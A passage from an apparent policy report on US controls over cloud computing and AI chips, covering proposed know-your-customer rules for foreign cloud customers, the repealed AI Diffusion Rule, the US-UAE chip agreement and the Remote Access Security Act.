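Russia's cloud companies gained more from the withdrawals than Zoho or ZenDiS did. When the American providers stopped serving a whole country, they stopped competing there, and thousands of businesses needed a new supplier at about the same time. The Russian clouds could spread their costs over all those customers. In terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, the cut-off had the same effect as a Russian ban on foreign clouds, but Russia did not have to persuade its own companies to accept it.

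When a cloud provider cuts off one organisation, local suppliers still have to compete with that provider for other customers. The ICC's 1,800 workstations bring ZenDiS little revenue, and Nayara went back to Microsoft. Any larger effect has to come from customers who still have their accounts but worry about losing them, and they can choose Microsoft if the local product is worse or more expensive.

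These onlookers may have more reason to worry about the smaller cases of the ICC and Nayara than about Russia's. A French bank could regard Russia's treatment as a consequence of invading Ukraine, and so unlikely to happen to France. It would find the ICC's case harder to dismiss, since the court is a lawful institution in an allied country and the United States objected to its legal decisions. Nayara was operating legally in India and lost its email because of who owned its shares. To limit the alarm, a government would therefore need to explain which conduct leads to refusal of service, and let customers challenge mistakes before they lose their data.

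Fear of losing service may also reduce the leverage of a government that did not impose the sanctions. The EU sanctioned Nayara, but an American company carried out the sanctions, and Indian officials who now prefer Zoho depend less on American providers. If enough of them switch, the United States will lose leverage, and the EU had little reason to consider that.

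## The proposed US identity checks for foreign cloud customers

Sanctions bar American cloud companies from serving certain customers, but the companies often know little about a customer beyond an email address and a means of payment. Since 2021 the US government has planned to require them to find out who their foreign customers are. The plan has never taken effect, so most evidence about how customers would react is predictions, many of them from companies that opposed the plan.

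### From hackers to AI developers

The plan began as a response to hacking. News emerged in 2020 that hackers linked to Russia had broken into US government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Hackers could rent an American server, use it for an attack and move to another before investigators caught up. They could also rent through foreign resellers, which buy capacity from American providers and sell it on, sometimes without recording who their customers are.

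The department asked for comments in September 2021, but the effort stalled when the industry objected, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024).

Interest in AI revived the idea. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that Chinese companies could rent the chips that export controls stopped them from buying. It proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks, modelled on the ones banks use, for customers who use more than a set amount of compute. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out when a customer crossed the threshold. They would report high-risk customers to the government, which could order them to deny service to some of those customers.

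Egan and Heim argued against banning all Chinese customers from the cloud because American companies would probably lose market share, while China would concentrate on building its own capacity or find access elsewhere. They preferred to keep Chinese developers on American machines, where a provider can see how much compute they use and cut them off at any time. Their scheme was therefore partly meant to avoid the switch to other sources of compute that critics of cloud controls predict.

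In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreigners who train large AI models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024. Its identity checks went further than Egan and Heim's scheme because they had no compute threshold and would apply to every foreign customer, including someone on a free trial.

### What the rule would require

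Suppose a Varnian start-up wants to train a model on an American cloud. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the rule would work as follows:

1. **Identification.** Before opening an account, the cloud company collects the start-up's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It also identifies anyone who owns at least 25% of the start-up or exercises substantial control over it. It verifies this information, logs the internet addresses from which the start-up connects, and keeps the records for at least two years after the account closes or was last used.
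2. **Resellers.** If the start-up rents through a Varnian reseller, the American company must make sure that the reseller carries out the same checks. If it knows that a reseller has failed to fix problems, it must end the relationship within 30 days.
3. **Certification.** Every year the cloud company certifies to the Commerce Department that its checks meet the rule. It describes its methods, lists its foreign resellers and gives the number of accounts whose foreign owners it could not verify.
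4. **Training reports.** If the start-up's model meets technical conditions that the department would set separately, the cloud company reports the training run within 15 days. The report names the start-up and gives the expected dates, the type of chip and the estimated number of operations. It also covers how the start-up protects its model's weights and any security breaches in the past four years.
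5. **Refusal.** The commerce secretary can prohibit accounts, or set conditions on them, for particular foreigners who use or resell American clouds for hacking. The secretary can do the same to everyone in a country where a significant number of people do so.

The cloud company would normally keep the start-up's identity records unless investigators asked for them, but it would send a training report straight to the government. Running an approved anti-abuse programme could exempt a cloud company from the identity checks, but not from reporting training runs.

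The rule would not cover American customers, but a cloud company would first have to establish that they and all their owners were American, which is hard to do online. The same difficulty arose in June 2026, when export controls forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The power to refuse customers has limits that resemble the binding promise in Clayton and colleagues' model. The secretary would have to explain each decision in writing, consider the harm to legitimate business, and renew the measure after a year. Cloud companies would not have to act for 180 days. The power covers only hacking. A Varnian military laboratory that trained a model for missile design might appear in a training report, but the secretary could use this rule to cut it off only if the laboratory, or enough other Varnians, also used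 American clouds for hacking.

Foreign customers would still have some reason to worry, because an honest start-up could lose its account over what others in its country had done, and the proposal sets out no way for it to appeal.

### An unfinished rule and a voluntary bill

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports but left his own 2021 order in place. AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed by December 2026. Supporters are still asking for one. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the lack of cloud identity checks as a gap the government should fill, with strong support in both parties. The January 2026 rule on H200 chips imposes a narrower duty, requiring Chinese buyers to check the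 identity of anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Congress has considered a milder approach. On 26 June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act. American law generally forbids cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government without legal process. The bill would let them report suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries, according to a press release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). Moolenaar says in the release that the bill will "require" companies to verify their users' identities, but the description of the bill includes no such requirement.

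Voluntary reporting would spare ordinary customers the paperwork, so fewer of them would have an immediate reason to leave. But a foreign customer could worry more about being reported, because the cloud company would judge what looks suspicious, whereas the 2024 proposal lists what companies must record and report. The customer might also never find out about a report.

### Four roles for a cloud company

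Heim and colleagues describe identity checks as part of a larger plan in which cloud companies help governments regulate AI in four ways. The 2024 proposal covers some of these four much more fully than others.

| Role | What the cloud company does | Place in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft and attack | Reports how customers protect their models |
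| Record keeper | Records who uses compute and how much | Keeps identity records and reports large training runs |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and some of their claims about their models | Checks identities, but relies largely on customers for details of training |
| Enforcer | Restricts customers who break the rules | Handles unverified accounts and carries out the secretary's refusals |

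As a securer, a cloud provider could protect a model's weights from theft, which might make an American cloud more attractive to foreign developers. Its records would help investigators trace a harmful model to the people who trained it. As a verifier, it could confirm that a customer had reported a training run above a legal threshold, or that a model had any license it needed. As an enforcer, it could refuse to run an unlicensed model or shut down one that was copying itself from computer to computer.

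Heim and colleagues also want cloud companies to keep records on American customers who train the most powerful models. This would let the government see risks that arise at home. It might also make the checks easier to defend abroad, because the United States would no longer single out foreigners.

Heim and colleagues propose an international framework to reduce the risk that customers will leave for countries with less oversight. It would address other governments' concerns and include privacy standards developed by industry. Egan and Heim also think their scheme needs consistent international standards to succeed in the long term.

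### What companies predicted and what anyone observed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarises the 21 comments on its 2021 notice, which was the first consultation. Some commenters were already warning that the threat of refusals would lose American companies business, because foreigners might move to providers based abroad. Many others supported keeping records on customers, though most worried about the cost.

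NetChoice (2024), a trade association for online businesses, made a similar prediction about the identity checks themselves, writing that many customers might move to foreign providers to avoid American oversight. CCIA, whose members include major American cloud companies, argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that the training reports would damage public trust in those companies. It also expected the checks to conflict with European privacy law, which limits how much personal data a company may collect. Neither group estimated how many customers would leave.

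The president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) gave a more detailed forecast, having heard from officials and companies while drafting a report on the abuse of American infrastructure. According to NSTAC (2023), some feared that Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba and Huawei would gain most, especially in emerging markets where customers worry less about Chinese data collection. They also feared that Europeans would see the checks as a new American surveillance programme and push harder for their own clouds. People under authoritarian governments might avoid American clouds in case their own security services obtained the records.

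Allison and Triolo cite only one reaction from foreign AI specialists, a report to President Emmanuel Macron by a group of French experts. The experts objected that the training reports endangered privacy and trade secrets, and that the scheme could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo suggest that Mistral, a French AI company with access to Macron, may have influenced the objection. They note that the plan had attracted much less attention in Europe and Japan than American chip controls.

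The Commerce Department estimated that compliance would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million, a range too wide to be of much use. It assumed that an employee would take about 20 minutes to identify and verify a customer. The estimate covers tasks such as checking customers and filing certifications, but not lost sales. Even the highest figure is about 0.1% of what customers spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the cost alone would be unlikely to drive many customers from the largest providers. It could matter more to a small hosting company.

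There is little direct evidence of how customers respond to identity checks. One company told NSTAC that another government's identity rules had significantly hurt its business in that country because customers did not want to provide the extra information. The draft report does not name the company or the country, or give the size of the loss. Still, the company's account suggests that customers may object to identity questions even when they are not at risk of being refused service.

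Customers who strongly feared the American proposal could also have left before it took effect. The three hyperscalers' share of the cloud market fell by only one percentage point in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so there is no sign that customers left in large numbers. But many foreign customers may never have heard of the proposal, and growing demand for AI could have hidden some losses.

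NSTAC heard that the most capable hackers would probably get round the checks by using stolen identities or appearing to be American, while other hackers might move to foreign providers that do not cooperate with the United States. The draft report notes that American agencies may disagree about whether such a move is bad. The FBI may prefer hackers to stay on American servers, where it can use court orders to investigate them, while the National Security Agency has more freedom to spy on servers abroad.

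### Why bank customers had less reason to leave

Banks have carried out identity checks for decades, so their experience offers a way to test these predictions. The rules spread through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. ECNL (2026), a European centre for non-profit law, describes it as the global standard-setter and watchdog. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, and the FATF publishes lists of those with weak controls.

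American banks have had to run formal customer identification programmes since 2003, and no obvious mass departure from those banks or the dollar followed. The dollar still accounts for about half of payments on SWIFT. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the checks, because the dollar's other advantages may have outweighed the inconvenience. NSTAC looked for data or a study that would support a proper comparison between bank and cloud checks but could not obtain either.

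One person told NSTAC that foreign customers had not complained about identity checks at banks because international banks outside the United States, especially in Europe, had to follow similar rules. Customers therefore had less reason to leave American banks. A Varnian exporter who disliked an American bank's questions would probably face much the same ones at a French bank. A bank that ignored the standards would also risk losing its relationships with foreign banks, and its customers could then lose the ability to make payments abroad.

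Some customers can still look for gaps in the system, such as offshore cryptocurrency platforms. FATF has responded by trying to bring these platforms under the same rules. According to New Kerala, it recommends that governments find them, license or register them, and punish those that do not comply.

Cloud customers could avoid identity checks more easily than bank customers can. NSTAC heard that no comparable identity regime existed for internet infrastructure outside the United States, so a Varnian start-up could avoid the American checks by choosing another country's provider. Unlike a bank, that provider would not need its foreign rivals' cooperation, but it would need chips. The United States could make identity checks a condition of selling them, as it already does with the H200. According to Egan and Heim, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, made a similar proposal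 in 2023 that only buyers who accepted minimum AI standards should get the best American chips. Such conditions could bring foreign clouds under the same rules, but they would also give foreign governments another reason to want chips from elsewhere.

Cloud companies also learn less from identity checks than banks do, because a bank can see the payments it handles, while a cloud company usually cannot see what its customers do with their machines. Some representatives told NSTAC that the checks were of limited use even in finance.

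Adopting the same identity checks worldwide may keep customers from switching providers to avoid them, but it also leaves people with good reasons for secrecy fewer alternatives. ECNL examines how governments have used anti-money-laundering rules to justify attacks on civil society. CCIA feared that foreign governments would copy the American cloud checks and similarly use them against dissidents and journalists.

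### Monitoring as preparation for refusal

Monitoring alone would probably drive away fewer customers than refusals would. The 2021 commenters whom the Commerce Department summarised linked the loss of business specifically to refusals. But monitoring can drive customers away too. The French experts objected to the reporting itself, and the company that spoke to NSTAC lost business over questions alone.

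Customers also have reason to see the checks as a step toward refusing them service. Egan and Heim call greater visibility "an essential prerequisite to effective action", and their scheme would let the government order cloud companies to turn customers away. The Commerce Department put identity checks and the power to refuse service in the same rule. Later laws could add to that power. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the department license remote access to controlled chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A cloud company that already knew its customers' identities could enforce such licenses much more quickly.

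Monitoring fewer customers would reduce the alarm. A joint industry letter published by CCIA (2024) asked the department to require training reports only for customers from "countries of concern", to avoid damaging relations with allies. That would spare a French or Japanese developer, but a Chinese company could try to hide behind a subsidiary in an exempt country. The identity checks would have to find the subsidiary's real owner.

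Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. American cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had filed its report. The Varnian start-up would have to report its training run to a Varnian ministry whether it used an American cloud, a Varnian one or its own machines, so it could no longer escape the duty by changing provider. The United States would learn less about the start-up than under its own rule, and would have to trust Varnia to pass on anything alarming.

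## The AI Diffusion Rule's country limits and the agreements that followed

The proposed identity checks would have let the United States see who was renting American computers. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the export licensing agency, BIS, announced a rule that went much further. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, limited how many AI chips most countries could buy but let approved cloud companies install many more. BIS abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. The United States has since negotiated access country by country, most extensively with the United Arab Emirates.

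### Three groups of countries

Earlier American chip controls applied mainly to China and other countries the United States considered risky. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the terms for each group in its analysis, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

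| Group | Members | AI chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and close allies such as Japan, France and the United Kingdom | No license for companies based there, once they certify how they will use the chips | No license for companies based there, if they store the weights securely |
| Middle | All countries outside the other two groups | A national quota, with exceptions | BIS presumes refusal |
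| Third | China, Russia, Iran and others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | BIS presumes refusal | BIS presumes refusal |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts 18 exempt allies and about 120 countries with caps. The capped countries included India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The rule also divided the European Union, exempting France and Germany but capping Poland, Austria and Portugal.

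### What a middle-group country could buy

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Each middle-group country, whatever its size, had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

Suppose a country called Varnia is in the middle group, with a national quota of 50,000 H100s. A Varnian university could order up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license. For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the quota ran out, and then refuse. If the national cloud bought 30,000 chips and a telecoms company bought 15,000, a carmaker that wanted 8,000 would find only 5,000 left. The Varnian government could double the quota to 100,000 by giving the United States certain assurances.

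An approved American cloud company could build in Varnia outside this quota. It could put up to 7% of its total AI computing power in any one middle-group country and up to 25% in the whole group, but had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of two million H100s could therefore install 140,000 in Varnia, nearly three times the basic national quota. In return, the approved company had to meet security standards, vet its customers, report to BIS and give 180 days' notice of each new site.

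Companies from any country in the first group could apply for this status, but the limits were percentages of what a company already owned, so they favoured the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. A Varnian cloud company could apply for a narrower approval, which covered one country at a time and came with a fixed allocation.

In Clayton and colleagues' model, a controlling state may tax foreign firms' home alternative to keep them dependent on its own service. The quota would have worked much like such a tax, because it would have made renting from an American company easier for Varnian customers than owning chips or renting them from a Varnian company.

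### Model weights as a controlled export

The rule also created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Perkins Coie, that was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models at the time, so the category covered no existing model.

The AI Diffusion Rule did not cover open-weight models, which anyone could already download. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, this threshold would rise and the rule would control fewer closed models.

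The category also covered foreign developers. If a Varnian company trained a large enough closed model in Varnia on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American license to send the weights to another country. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an American cloud provider that helped a Varnian customer train such a model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to apply. A provider that did neither might be liable for helping to break the law. The category later figured in the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models.

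### Two predictions about the middle group

BIS (2025) wrote that the changes would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". The idea was that foreign users who could rent enough computing from trusted companies would have little reason to look elsewhere, so the United States could set conditions on their use of AI. The quotas would stop anyone from assembling a very large cluster outside those conditions. Egan and Heim had argued similarly for keeping Chinese customers on American machines.

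Opponents expected the quotas to have the opposite effect. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would doubt whether America could supply them and would turn to China. Nvidia also spoke out against the rule. Both companies had commercial reasons to object. Nvidia stood to lose sales, and although the rule would have given Microsoft an advantage over foreign clouds, the 7% and 25% limits would have restricted its own expansion.

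European officials complained mainly about how the rule ranked their countries. On the day of the announcement, the EU commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to restrictions on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. They were asking for more American chips, not threatening to stop using them. But a government that learns it is a second-tier ally may become warier of relying on American supply.

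### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, BIS said that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The US government had accepted part of the objection to the rule before anyone could measure how many customers the rule would drive away.

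BIS also issued guidance warning that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made with American technology without permission, so using them anywhere, or even storing or servicing them, could break American law. Middle-group countries now had less reason to buy Chinese chips and faced more legal risk if they did.

The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the announcement's effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026. It also finds that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

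The department had meanwhile drafted a replacement. BIS submitted a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that exporters would have needed approval for shipments worldwide. Officials would have considered how much computing power a buyer wanted and whether its government had an agreement with the United States.

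3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, a less reliable source, says the draft set tiers by order size, the lowest covering up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and demanded investment from foreign companies. If so, the draft would have replaced a fixed quota with a price for access, much like the payment in Clayton and colleagues' model. An official called the draft preliminary, and the government gave no reason for withdrawing it. In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

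BIS removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists the country quotas and the caps on approved data centres among the deletions. BIS kept its claim to control foreign-made chips worldwide if they depend on American technology.

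### What replaced the quotas

The November 2026 rule that removed the quotas also restricted data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies and added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Singapore without a license, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. The Diffusion Rule had given American clouds a similar advantage in about 120 countries.

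Singapore first responded by negotiating. Its government said it was discussing the details with American authorities and did not condone companies using Singapore to get round other countries' laws, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, a government minister, said Singapore wanted "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. These statements came within days of the announcement, too early to rule out a later move to other suppliers.

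The Trump administration has also tried to make American AI easier to buy. In July 2025 the president ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), aims to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The Commerce Department launched the programme that October to promote "full-stack" packages, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. These packages combine chips, cloud services, models and applications, so a foreign buyer can get a complete system from American suppliers. The department invited proposals from April to June 2026 and planned to decide on each within 60 days of receiving a complete application, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026).

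The programme has much the same aim as the Diffusion Rule, but it offers customers help instead of rationing their supply. As in the economic model, a better American offer makes customers less likely to leave and gives the United States more that it can later threaten to withdraw. A cautious buyer might want the American chips but choose its own cloud and models.

### Whether the rule drove customers away

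BIS never enforced the quotas, so they could have driven buyers to alternatives only through fear or expectation. Buyers had four months to react before BIS dropped the rule, which is short compared with the time needed to plan and build a data centre. India, a large buyer in the middle group, kept ordering American hardware. About two weeks after the rule's announcement, its information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented a national pool of about 18,700 AI chips, most of them Nvidia's. India had already planned the pool, so this suggests only that the rule did not immediately change its plans.

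A customer that wanted to switch to Chinese chips would have struggled to get enough of them, because Huawei cannot meet demand within China. If even a few countries had tried to replace a 50,000-chip quota with Huawei's Ascend chips, they would have competed with Chinese developers for them. A country that only needed to run trained models could have managed with fewer chips or used a Chinese cloud. The prediction that quotas would send customers to China was therefore more plausible for everyday AI services than for training large models, and for 2030 than for 2025.

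The rule failed as a control because the United States withdrew it. The stated diplomatic reasons fit the objection to cloud controls, but American companies had also lobbied against the rule, and a new president had little reason to defend his predecessor's policy. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of whether customers would have left. It does make any later American promise less credible, because in less than two years the government issued a worldwide rule, stopped enforcing it, drafted and withdrew another, and then put new limits on five countries.

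### The Emirates' bargain

The Emirates had needed American licenses for advanced chips since 2023, so they had reason to worry about access well before the Diffusion Rule. They had also begun to develop their own AI, and a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released its first Falcon models, with open weights, in 2023. That year G42, the country's leading AI company, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In this case American pressure pushed an important customer away from Chinese suppliers, the reverse of what the rule's opponents predicted.

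On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI. According to Morgan Lewis, it included a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. If each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, one gigawatt could run more than 600,000 of them. That is over twelve times the basic quota under the Diffusion Rule, though approved American cloud providers could have built some of that capacity outside the quota.

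Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the rule that put much of this into law on 10 July 2026. It moved the Emirates into a group of favoured countries, but kept the license requirement for advanced chips unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. Three kinds of recipient are on it:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify automatically.
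- G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, and to keep it they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

BIS also promised to look favourably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. It cited the UAE's military cooperation and its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States as reasons for closer ties, and few other countries can offer that much in return for chips.

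### What the United States kept

The United States has kept control over which organisations in the Emirates can get advanced chips without a license. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that the UAE's upgrade preserved the existing license requirement. Approved recipients must also obey the rules on prohibited uses and users, so G42 could not simply pass its chips to a Chinese military laboratory. The US government can still order an American company that owns a data centre there to refuse a customer.

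But BIS no longer reviews each shipment to an approved buyer, and the rule does not limit how many chips such a buyer can purchase. The defence ministry can own chips outright, which gives the United States less lasting control than renting them out would. If the two governments fell out, the United States could stop further sales and support but could not switch off the ministry's machines. The Emirates would also have some leverage over American companies with expensive data centres there.

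The Emirates cannot rely fully on the agreement either. BIS issued the July rule without public consultation, put it into effect the same day, and could remove a company from the list just as quickly. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a partner has reason to keep building alternatives when the controlling state can break its promise so easily. For now, the Emirates can do so by using American chips to train their own models and engineers, but they still depend on the chip maker.

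Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to become a template for agreements with other Gulf countries. How much control it gives the United States will depend partly on what "become U.S. companies" means, which the rule does not define. If G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, had to move its headquarters to the United States, it would answer directly to American law, and the Emirates' domestic alternative to American providers would also come under American control. If G42 only had to change its paperwork, it could keep buying chips while its owners in Abu Dhabi still decided how to use them.

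## The Remote Access Security Act and chips rented to Chinese companies

American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them over the internet in someone else's data centre. The rule that removed the Diffusion Rule's quotas in November 2026 also dealt with this older problem. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use as well as sales. Critics of such a ban make the usual objection that cloud controls drive users beyond their reach. Chinese developers who lose their rented Nvidia chips can turn to Huawei.

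### Why renting did not count as exporting

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that renting out computing generally involves none of these, because the chip stays where it is. The customer sends in data and a program and gets back a result.

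BIS took this view of cloud computing in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated software similarly, so a foreigner could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it.

In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license to buy advanced chips wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips without a license, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them all to the subsidiary.

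### How much Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies were renting chips soon after the first chip controls. The speech-recognition company iFlytek could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips after October 2022 but could still rent them through third parties, according to CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. A company that rents chips for long enough can train its models much as if it owned the chips.

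Later deals were larger. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a blog post from a data centre contractor and not the strongest source, reports that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It also mentions a $1.2 billion rental deal for Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies. Moonshot rented most of its Nvidia chips abroad.

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, cites reports suggesting that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of at least 670,000 H100s in 2026. That would add about 60% to the advanced compute China has by other means, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources. Rented chips would then make up more than a third of the total, or nearly half using the ServerNews figure of about a million rented H100s.

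Both figures are estimates, because cloud companies do not publish how much of their capacity Chinese customers use, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore may look like any other local business.

### What the two versions of the bill say

The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can license. The House text, H.R. 2683 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under American export jurisdiction, over a network and from a different location than the item. The definition applies only if the commerce secretary determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Even negligent access counts, though the bill does not make criminal charges easier to prove.

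The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22. It would let BIS decide which chips, customers and uses need a license, but bans no rentals itself. The secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations and their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

The Senate version, S. 3519, is narrower in three ways:

| | House bill | Senate bill |
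|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| To what | Anything under American export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Through what | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service only |

The new power would cover a French company that rents chips in Virginia under the House version of the bill, but not under the Senate's. Some House members may not have noticed this difference. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that remote access meant access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, which describes the Senate bill. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that foreign governments and industry groups are wary of such a broad power over an international service. By limiting the power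 to listed countries, the Senate version would give customers elsewhere something closer to the binding promise in Clayton and colleagues' model.

IAPS thinks the Senate bill is too narrow because it covers only infrastructure as a service. The bill would apply to a Chinese laboratory that rents bare machines and sets up its own training software, but not to one that uses a managed platform, where the cloud company runs the machines and the laboratory supplies its data and model. The chips and the finished model could be identical in both cases. IAPS therefore wants the bill to include platforms but still apply only to items on the Commerce Control List.

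The House text seems to go further and cover finished software that people use online. IAPS says this could let BIS control access to American AI models as well as to chips. It does not rule out such a power but wants Congress to set clear limits on it.

### Where the bill stands

As of early December 2026 the bill is not law. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, which has not passed the current version either. In June 2026 the bill's House sponsor, Michael Lawler, offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Lawler (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). A coalition letter published by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tougher policy towards China, also asked Congress to include it in the defence bill. The letter describes the Remote Access Security Act as requiring American providers to check their customers' identities.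 The House text contains no such requirement, though BIS could impose one through its licenses.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, lists the three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the NDAA in July, and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them. But Faisal reports that by 4 December one of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, contained language aimed at Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of S. 3519, backed it. Congress may therefore act on remote access without passing the Remote Access Security Act under its own name. The final text will show whether Congress has adopted the Senate's narrow definition.

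### The rule that came before the law

The Commerce Department issued its November rule without waiting for Congress. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The rule requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be at least three times that threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A data centre that switches to serving Chinese companies with chips it already has may also need a license.

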